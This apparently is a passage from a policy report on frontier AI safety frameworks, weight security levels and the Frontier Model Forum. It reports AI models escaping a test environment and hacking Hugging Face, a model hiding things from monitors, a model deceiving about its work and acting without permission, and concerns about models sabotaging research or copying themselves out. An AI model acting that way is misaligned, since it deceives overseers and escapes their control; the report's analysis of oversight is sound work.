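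| Identification: finding the risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: measuring risks against a limit | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest in governance. Only Anthropic described a role like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven companies scored zero on internal audits. Companies have the least excuse here, because banks have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, whereas nobody yet knows how to measure the chance that a model will help a terrorist.

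Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. They also tended to write that they "may consider" important steps such as a pause, often without saying who would make the final decision. An outsider would struggle to show that a company had broken such a commitment.

The scores have serious limitations. Stelling and colleagues graded documents rather than conduct, and a company with a vague policy might be very careful in practice. They also checked whether a commitment was present more than whether it was good, and another team might have scored the same passages differently. The low scores may partly reflect the comparison with aviation, which had decades of accidents to learn from.

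Evidence of whether companies follow their policies is harder to find, and some of the best comes from the companies themselves. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy and admitted several lapses. It had completed one set of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended the interval between tests from three months to six, saying this would prevent rushed work. The longer interval may do so, but it is also a small example of a company changing a rule after failing to meet it.

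### What Anthropic changed in version 3.0

Anthropic made a much larger change on 24 February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy dropped its public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

| Subject | Before | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready, with an exception if rivals went ahead without them | No general commitment to pause |
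| Chemical and biological weapons | "ASL-3" safeguards, Anthropic's name for its stricter set | The same safeguards, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by states | Anthropic would have to defend against it once its models passed a higher threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that does AI research | Make a case that the risks are under control once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and no duty to make that case |
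| Reporting | System cards for individual models | Also an overall Risk Report every three to six months, and a public list of safety goals |

Anthropic also kept its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance, and an annual outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. It added a promise to try to match a competitor's safeguards if they are more effective and cost about the same.

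Its main argument for the change is that one company can't bring the risk of an AI catastrophe down to an acceptable level alone, because that risk depends on every leading developer. If Anthropic paused while others carried on, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose much of its ability to do safety research. The world might then be less safe than if Anthropic had kept going.

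Anthropic originally expected that when a model passed a threshold, the result would persuade governments and other companies to act too. But the test results were too ambiguous to persuade anyone, and American politics turned towards competitiveness and growth. A single company may also be unable to implement some of the safeguards for later thresholds. RAND, for example, considers its highest security level currently unachievable and expects that companies would need help from national security agencies to reach it.

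Williams and Freund also mention an argument about incentives. If crossing a threshold means a very expensive pause, a company has a reason to decide that its model hasn't crossed it. A softer rule could produce more honest assessments.

The collective-action argument is reasonable, and METR anticipated it in 2023. But METR would have allowed a company to continue only after it had exhausted the alternatives and openly declared that its work was unsafe. Anthropic's new Risk Reports could serve a similar purpose, because they allow Anthropic to say that the risk is too high and proceed anyway, though it is unclear whether Anthropic would ever say this about itself.

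Critics had reason to feel misled. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic had called its commitment to pause or delay "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the original policy, but the policy's exception for reckless rivals was in a footnote. The exception applied only in an "extreme emergency" in the first version, but Anthropic broadened it in the second to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

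Williams and Freund work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) but write in a personal capacity. They first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. They think it is better for a company to admit its constraints than to maintain a promise it won't honour, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also value the Risk Reports, especially because these cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

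Williams and Freund have substantial concerns, though. Without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to release a model whose risks are unacceptable. A real pause would have shown the world that the danger was serious, while a worrying paragraph in a long report will attract much less attention. Anthropic also sets its own goals and grades its own progress. Other companies may copy the weaker promises without the extra reporting. They also argue that if Anthropic believes only regulation can solve the problem, it should be lobbying harder for it.

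Anthropic has since made some smaller revisions. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. It also announced that it had met two of its safety goals, one of which required it only to launch some ambitious security research projects, not to complete them successfully.

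### Pause commitments at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI had loosened its rules ten months before Anthropic. It had originally said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). In April 2025 it changed this so that it could release a "High" model with suitable safeguards.

That part of the change is easy to defend, because a model capable of great harm can still be fairly safe to release if its safeguards work. A more worrying addition says OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another company releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Under the conditions quoted in *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025), OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep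 its safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met those conditions. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* also reports that the company was by then relying more on automated tests to keep up with faster product development. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the new structure more sensible but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI didn't specify how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked. OpenAI did keep one firm rule, which is that if a model reaches the "Critical" level, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the standard for that level.

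Google DeepMind's terms are looser. The September 2025 version of its framework gave only examples of the conditions under which it would consider a model safe enough to develop further. One was that the model's security matches what other companies apply to similar models, and another was that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. A company could meet either condition without reaching any fixed standard of safety. In April 2026 Google DeepMind (2025) added "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the update is an improvement overall, but the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

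Meta made the plainest promise of the three. It would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it couldn't reduce the risk, and it wouldn't release one that reached the high threshold. But a model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Taken literally, that wording might exclude a Meta model if a rival's model could already do the same. Meta could also move a model to a lower threshold if it found that attackers faced other obstacles.

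Five companies, including Meta, published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). The institute concluded that the frameworks still had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides.

Several of these policies now include comparisons with rivals, which could weaken all of the policies together. If Corvid may relax its safeguards when a competitor does, and the competitor has the same clause, one careless release can allow both to relax their safeguards. The next company can then cite both as grounds for relaxing its own.

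### Anthropic's stronger safeguards of May 2025

The best evidence that a framework changed a decision comes from May 2025, when Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards and cited its framework as the reason. Anthropic says it developed its classifiers for blocking dangerous content in order to comply with its own standard for chemical and biological weapons.

The dates support this. Anthropic set out the if-then rule in 2023 and described the planned classifiers in October 2024, seven months before it switched the safeguards on. It also says it has applied safeguards as a precaution when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold. A company trying to avoid its commitments could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

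There are two reasons for caution. First, Anthropic is the main source for its own motives, and it might have built some of these defences anyway, to avoid the scandal of helping a terrorist. Second, it narrowed the security half of the standard in the same month. From 14 May, the standard excluded theft by sophisticated insiders and by any insiders working for a state, whereas before it had excluded only *highly* sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but employees with access to the weights are an obvious means of stealing them.

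The decision also tested only the easier half of METR's rule, because Anthropic built the safeguards at what it considered a reasonable cost and never had to choose between its policy and a long delay.

### OpenAI's August pause and its cancelled release

OpenAI came closer to that choice in the summer of 2026. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

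OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. It cited the framework as a reason, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown.

The two-week training pause that OpenAI disclosed on 18 August is a less clear case. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that it was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both the hack and Astra's possible Critical rating. But two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) described the pause as following the hack and intended to make the company's training systems more secure. The hack therefore looks like the main cause, though the framework probably affected how OpenAI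 treated Astra afterwards.

It is debatable whether OpenAI fully followed its own rule. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls, while a significant amount of other work stayed on hold. OpenAI can argue that the rule allowed development to resume wherever it had specified adequate safeguards, but OpenAI also judged whether they were adequate.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. It also delayed its largest planned training run of this kind until 28 August. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for prohibited hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. OpenAI also gave models opportunities to attack nearby systems instead of doing their assigned task. The previous model tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

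OpenAI then confirmed the Critical rating and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI also acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was better than its predecessor at hiding things from monitors when testers told it to. The framework slowed OpenAI down for a few weeks and probably made the release safer, but it didn't lead to a long halt.

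Later that month, on the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. Jain said it also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

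Jain said that the model didn't quite meet OpenAI's bar for safety and alignment, but the report doesn't mention the Preparedness Framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) likewise attributed the decision to the company's "safety standards", without naming the framework as the reason.

This isn't very surprising, because the thresholds concern what a model *can* do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of dangerous ability, and lying to users about finished work isn't one of them. The framework may still have influenced the decision indirectly, since OpenAI requires safeguards against unauthorised actions by any model at the Critical level. But a developer without thresholds could have made the same decision after seeing the same test results.

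### Anthropic's training delay of November 2026

Anthropic had also begun to slow down by then. In early September 2026 it announced temporary changes to its pace of development. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step but the world needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

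On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. He said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no particular incident had prompted it. It looks like a decision that Anthropic's policy allowed but didn't require, since the company had dropped its general pause commitment nine months earlier. No model had triggered a required pause by passing a threshold.

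Sceptics of version 3.0 had feared that Anthropic would be less willing to stop once it no longer had to. The delay is some evidence against that, although six weeks is a short time and Anthropic chose the length and the conditions for resuming. A fixed rule would have let outsiders predict the delay and object if it didn't happen. Without one, they have to wait for the company to announce its decision. They also can't see when it starts training a model, so unless METR's team inside Anthropic or another evaluator confirms the dates, the public has only Anthropic's word that the delay took place.

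## RAND's security levels for protecting model weights

The safeguards in a company's safety policy only work on copies of the model that the company controls. Thieves who copy the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the classifiers that block dangerous answers or anyone watching for misuse. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security* that they can also remove the model's safety training. The company can't cut off their access or get the model back.

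RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) explains why the weights are an attractive target. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief avoids that expense, along with the data collection and research, and needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and computers to run it on. RAND put the running cost at under half a cent per 750 words. It also found that at least one, and arguably two, of the best models of their time had been leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's in 2023 and Mistral's in 2024.

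Weights are easier to guard than most secrets, though. They can fill terabytes, so copying them is fairly easy to spot, and most work with a model doesn't require reading the whole file. Unless it releases the model openly, a company can therefore keep the weights on a few machines and limit what leaves them.

### Five levels for five classes of attacker

RAND's team interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies, listed 38 kinds of attack, and sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. Experts then helped estimate how feasible each attack was for each class, on a scale from 1 to 5. A defence against an attack generally belongs to the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Eight of the 38 attacks are probably feasible only for the top two classes, so a company that worries only about criminals can skip the defences against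 those eight.

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Typical protections |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
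| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on who can use the weights, software that makes copying hard, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed hackers and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption during use, four independent layers |
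| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, extremely reliable suppliers, eight independent layers |

The same country could be the attacker at both SL4 and SL5. The main difference is how much it wants the model. RAND's SL4 attackers include states that can run operations at that level more than 100 times a year, while SL5 covers the handful of operations that a state gives its highest priority.

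RAND calls the levels "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime", and nobody issues certificates for reaching them. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an SL5 attacker. A company's claim to have SL4 security is therefore less precise than it sounds.

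### What changes between SL3 and SL4

RAND doesn't estimate the cost of either level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) gives a rough idea of the staff needed for security near SL3. Anthropic expected about 5–10% of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks.

SL4 costs more, largely because a company can no longer trust ordinary software and general-purpose hardware at the most sensitive points. It needs specialised equipment there and may have to change how it sets up its data centres. It also has to vet its investors, periodically test its employees' integrity, and prioritise preventing leaks over its other goals.

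Moving from SL3 to SL4 would noticeably change daily work. Suppose a researcher at Corvid, the imaginary developer, wants to study the numbers inside a model as it runs. At SL3, the researcher uses an approved tool that makes it hard to copy the weights, and security staff monitor the session. At SL4, the researcher may also have to work on a locked-down computer, leave their phone outside and wait for some requests to be reviewed. The hardware limits how much data can leave, so the researcher may have to redesign a large experiment.

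These limits can slow a theft enough for the company to notice it. If Corvid's weights filled two terabytes and the hardware released only one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy them. That rate is plenty for a small team reading text but far too low for a chatbot with millions of users. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought it would severely disrupt legitimate use without stopping thieves.

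They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought such a large reduction unnecessary or unworkable. Better tools would ease the disagreement, because a researcher who can run an experiment through a restricted interface doesn't need access to the weight file.

### Which companies name a level

RAND wrote the levels partly for companies that had promised in their frontier safety frameworks to protect against certain attackers but had not specified the measures this would require. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both used RAND's labels.

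| Company | Dangerous capability | Security level named | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Substantially helping someone cause mass casualties | SL2 | Company plan in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the industry in 2026 |
| Anthropic | Automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up | Roughly SL4 | Recommendation to the industry in 2026 |
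| OpenAI | Making biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely | None | Company policy in 2025 |

The entries for Google DeepMind and OpenAI come from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* by Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report. Nevo objected that SL2 wouldn't stop crime syndicates or insiders, and that OpenAI hadn't committed to any concrete security measures. OpenAI did impose stricter security rules on its Astra model in August 2026, but under its own framework.

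Anthropic's policy of May 2025 listed RAND's report among the guidance to follow where appropriate. The policy's ASL-3 security standard covered nearly the same attackers as RAND's SL3, including criminal hackers, terrorists and corporate spies. The main gap was that it excluded insiders with access to the weights, since reducing the risk from insiders is one of RAND's main goals for SL3.

Anthropic reasoned that a biological catastrophe would probably require many people to get access to an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get it through a jailbreak than through theft. This may be true, but one employee could give everyone access by posting the weights online, and Anthropic couldn't patch the stolen copies the way it can patch a jailbreak.

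The same policy called for a higher standard, ASL-4, to stop theft by states. Anthropic required at least ASL-4 for models that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and expected to need it for models that would substantially help a state's weapons programme. Anthropic never defined the standard in detail, but Williams and Freund treat it as equivalent to RAND's SL4.

When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it adopted RAND's SL4 label but stopped promising to reach that level on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) lists SL4 only in a column of "ambitious industry-wide recommendations". Anthropic itself plans to keep security at least as strong as ASL-3 and to carry out ambitious research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers.

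Anthropic could still end up bound to something like SL4. It has committed to delaying its work if it has a model that could automate AI research and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong case, along the lines of its industry recommendations, that the risks were contained. But Anthropic would decide whether it had such a lead, and the commitment would end if it thought the lead had gone.

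Nevo argues that companies might not pay for strong security on their own, because they bear only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with their models and because they may lose ground to rivals that spend less on protection. Anthropic's retreat from SL4 fits the second reason well, since the company said it worried about falling behind less careful developers.

RAND clearly influenced the wording of these policies, which use terms such as "RAND SL4". But companies also influenced RAND. The experts it thanks include security chiefs from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies that later cited the scale were probably already using some of the measures.

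### How secure the companies are

The best public estimate comes from Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to prepare AI companies for the highest level. In May 2025 she guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving firmly into SL3. She thought a few might have begun some SL4 measures, while others were much further behind.

Thiergart said that this was her own estimate and that the companies don't publish such information. She works closely with their security staff, so it is an informed guess, but it is now 18 months old and outsiders can't check it. It suggests that some companies were better protected than their policies required, so a company that has promised only SL2 may well have gone beyond it.

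No outside body appears to have publicly confirmed that any leading developer meets a particular RAND level. A study of the companies' commitments to the White House gave the companies low scores for weight security. Anthropic says it has had ASL-3 security in place since May 2025, but the company judged this itself, against its own standard.

Companies wouldn't have to reveal their defences to the public, because an inspector could see the details in private and publish only the result. RAND separately studied how nuclear, chemical and healthcare companies come to follow security rules, and found that a system of such rules needs capable institutions to run it, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. The security levels provide a draft of the requirements, and the other three are mostly missing for AI companies.

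### From weights to algorithmic insights

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to the techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper, which a company can lose even if its weights are perfectly secure. The paper identified 44 ways for these insights to leak and matched five insight security levels to the same five classes of attacker.

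The ideas are valuable because they let a company do more with the same computers. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but the model will eventually become outdated. A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, if the thief has enough chips, data and skilled engineers. A state with a large AI programme might therefore prefer the method, while a criminal group would probably prefer the weights.

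Insights are also much harder to protect than a terabyte of weights, which can sit on a guarded server. An idea worth billions of dollars may fit into a few sentences, and employees can accidentally give it away at a conference or over a drink. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated such human leaks as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know all of it. The first two insight levels are mostly good ordinary security and would hardly disrupt work. The third adds formal rules for classifying information and a programme to detect insider threats. At the top two levels, a company might have to restrict its researchers' travel and conversations and move them into shielded offices. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect this to hurt productivity more than protecting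 weights does, because the secrets are spread across the whole organisation.

A company can choose different levels for its weights and its insights. For example, it could aim for SL4 for its weights and only the second level for its insights if it thinks thieves are more interested in the weights. RAND takes no position on which insights should be secret, since sharing some of them could benefit science and society.

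Compartmentalisation can also conflict with openness inside a company. In July 2026, Anthropic dropped its requirement to show the complete version of its Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, saying that some information was too sensitive to share that widely. It now promises to show the complete version to at least 200 employees. Other cleared staff still get a lightly redacted version, but fewer people can now check the full safety argument and object to it.

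### The October 2026 incidents

Two incidents in October 2026 raised questions about security at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty.

If the accusation is true, the device threatened insights and business plans more than weights, because weights are terabytes of numbers that a recording of a meeting can't capture. The case would show that an insider could get a device into a sensitive room, but it would reveal almost nothing about the defences around OpenAI's weights.

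In the other incident, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral also said the agents reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for outside security testers. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

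The intrusion is evidence of a weakness, because RAND asks companies to review their suppliers' security from SL2 upwards. But it doesn't show that Anthropic has failed to reach SL3. A company can protect its weights well even if its payroll is less secure, and RAND's approach encourages it to put the most effort into the weights.

The absence of a reported theft doesn't show that the weights are safe. Neither incident is known to have involved a serious attempt to steal them, and the statements that nobody took them come from the companies. Both companies may be right, but the lack of reports is weak evidence about the most capable attackers, because many national security experts told RAND that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

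### The SL5 standard

RAND's 2024 report described SL5 only in outline. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a more detailed first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for the SL5 Task Force. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding they need it.

RAND considers an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

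*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a draft overlay on NIST's catalogue of security controls. NIST leaves blanks in many controls for each organisation to fill in, and the overlay fills some of them and adds stricter advice. For example, one NIST control restricts who may enter a facility without an escort but lets the organisation decide which clearance they need. The draft limits unescorted access to staff in the highest of five trust tiers and requires two authorised people to be present at all times. The online version, updated in June, has 43 controls in ten families, such as access control, personnel security and supply chains.

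Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside that network, it would store the weights in even more isolated enclaves, where only tested and approved code could run. Each enclave would occupy a single building with radio shielding and double-door entrances that admit one person at a time. Physical limits on outgoing data would make large-scale copying impossible even if other defences failed, so staff would have to move large amounts of data between buildings on encrypted drives. That could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres.

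These rules would make it very hard to serve a model to the public. Thiergart and colleagues intend them for a company close to fully automating AI research, which earns more by using its best model for internal research than by serving it to customers. They also want to guard against models that sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. This worry is reasonable after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment in July, but the first draft has no measures specifically for it.

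Security leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic contributed to the draft. The Task Force notes that contributors don't necessarily endorse everything in it, and neither company appears to have promised so far to follow it.

### Whether to prepare for SL5 now

In 2024, RAND judged SL5 impossible, and several of the obstacles remain, so critics can reasonably ask why anyone should write a standard that nobody can meet. Nobody can reliably detect training data that a skilled attacker has poisoned. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether private companies can vet their staff well enough without government help, or secure long-distance connections against the strongest states. They also want some protections that current AI chips lack.

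Ordinary government security methods don't suit AI companies well. Thiergart argued that US security clearances take too long, that many key engineers aren't US citizens, and that few of them would move to a remote site in the desert. She also thought that the strict compartmentalisation common in government would reduce productivity too much.

The main reply is that the long delays are a reason to begin early. Chip designers need years to add security features, and a company can't quickly turn an ordinary data centre into a shielded one. Nevo argues that if US national security depended on protecting these models tomorrow, the country would be years from being able to do it. Nevo adds that preparing the tools doesn't by itself slow AI development, because companies and governments can decide later whether to use them.

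This is a strong argument for starting on buildings and chips, where the main obstacle is time. It is weaker for unsolved research problems, because starting early doesn't guarantee a breakthrough. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars and wants the US government to own them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* offers a design for facilities that would run trained models at SL5, with one-way data links and fixed software.

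Thiergart and colleagues aim for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, which may be too late. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so if both meet their targets, the model that most needs SL5 could exist before that protection is ready.

RAND generally advises companies to complete one security level before investing heavily in the next, because a shielded building is of little use if a less secure copy of the weights is stored on another server. If a company needs to move up several levels within a few years, RAND suggests starting the slowest parts of the higher levels while finishing the lower ones.

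## The Frontier Model Forum and the planned industry standards body

The Frontier Model Forum gives its six member companies a private channel for telling each other about attempts to steal or trick their models, so that rivals can protect their own. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan a second body, which would set standards for testing models and accredit the auditors who check them.

### Who can join and who decides

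To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A model released in December 2026 would therefore have to outperform those already in wide use in December 2025. A developer several months behind the leaders could meet this definition, which the Forum deliberately made broad to bring in more companies that could contribute.

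A member must also support outside evaluations, have safety reviews that could delay or suspend a release, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. A company could meet all these conditions without ever having delayed a release.

Chris Meserole is the Forum's executive director. According to the Forum's annual report, at least four of the six board members had jobs in policy or public affairs. In 2024 the Forum promised a global advisory board of leaders from across the AI field in an earlier version of *Our mission*, but it no longer mentions one. Because only member companies are represented on its board, the Forum is unlikely to recommend anything that several of them firmly oppose.

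### Reports and research grants

By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 short issue briefs and five longer technical reports, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications*. The technical reports explain how to carry out a frontier safety framework. They cover testing for dangerous abilities, setting thresholds, choosing safeguards, using outside assessors and managing the risk of advanced hacking.

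Some of the briefs deal with practical problems that a single company would struggle to settle. One from March 2025 sorts the results of biology tests into those that companies should publish, those they should show only to trusted experts, and those they should keep private. Another, from May 2025, describes an "emerging industry consensus" on a core threshold for biological risk. The consensus must be fairly loose, because OpenAI and Google DeepMind still define their thresholds quite differently.

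The Forum also manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant helped fund the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on solving practical problems in virus research, many with photographs from laboratory work. Companies, regulators and academics can use it to check whether a model gives expert-level help. Grants like this are probably the fund's most useful, since a shared test lets outsiders compare models from different companies. But $12 million is a small sum for companies that can spend far more training a single model.

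### How the information-sharing agreement works

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the most serious risks from frontier AI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that it covers:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and poisoned training data.
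- **Threats** are attempts to get into a model or manipulate it without permission. Members can share who might be behind an attack, how it works and what signs it leaves.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Suppose that Corvid, the imaginary developer, has joined the Forum and finds a new jailbreak that gets its model to give advice on nerve agents. Sharing it would go roughly like this:

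1. Corvid checks that the finding belongs to one of the three categories. A jailbreak does, but the price or launch date of Corvid's next model doesn't.
2. It sends the jailbreak confidentially, through the Forum, to safety and security teams at the other members. The agreement doesn't extend to other companies or to governments.
3. A rival that receives it can use it only for certain safety and security purposes. There are nine of these, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, including improving safeguards, writing tests and training a model to refuse similar requests.
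4. The rival tries the jailbreak on its own model and, if it works, fixes the weakness.

Corvid could also have kept the jailbreak to itself, because the agreement is voluntary.

The agreement offers less legal protection than it may seem to, because companies can't exempt themselves from antitrust law by signing a contract with each other. They can only keep their conversations to subjects that are unlikely to violate it. The Forum spent about a year working with its members' lawyers on the agreement's scope, and says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure that members comply with antitrust law.

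In June 2026, the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee that companies still needed clear guidance on what security information they could share under antitrust and export control law (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). The International Center for Law & Economics notes that when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. It suggests that antitrust worries may discourage joint work on unreleased models. Such tests could do the most good on unreleased models, since a company can still fix them before anyone uses them.

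### What members say they have shared

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had used the agreement to share security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used it to develop guidance and test data for requests that could have a harmless or a dangerous purpose, such as a question about a virus. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

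This is evidence that the companies put the agreement into practice, the third of the five levels of adoption, but outsiders can't verify it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had noted a few months earlier that it was unclear how the agreement was being implemented and used, and the February update added no numbers. The Forum has good reasons to keep working jailbreaks secret, but it could publish how many its members had shared, how many of those worked on another company's model, and how long the fixes took, without helping attackers much. Evidence that members fixed the jailbreaks quickly would be more reassuring than a large number shared.

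The channel also reaches only six companies. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wasn't a Forum member, so a warning sent only through the channel wouldn't have reached it directly. The Forum says it intends to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers, and to explore sharing with governments.

### Cooperation against the copying of models

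In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect "adversarial distillation" by Chinese competitors. This is the best-known use of the Forum's channel, and it protects the members' business as well as the public.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers, so that it gains much of the other's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes adversarial when someone does it to another company's model against that company's terms, often covertly. For example, the copier might ask the model thousands of difficult questions and try to get it to write out its full reasoning as well as its answers.

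Sharing information should help because the copying is hard to recognise. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges in *Adversarial Distillation* that every common method also has innocent uses. If Corvid sees 2,000 new accounts asking chemistry questions in the same odd format, the accounts may belong to a copier or to students on a large university course. If two rivals saw the same format in the same week, a university course is much less likely.

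The safety argument is that the student can learn the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier publishes the weights, anyone can use those abilities for hacking or worse. This is a real danger, but companies would want to stop competitors from copying their products even if the copies were safe. The cooperation is therefore weak evidence that members would share information when doing so helped the public and cost them money. Outsiders can't judge its results, because Bloomberg's account relied on unnamed sources and the companies haven't published a count of the attempts they stopped.

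### The plan for a Standards Authority

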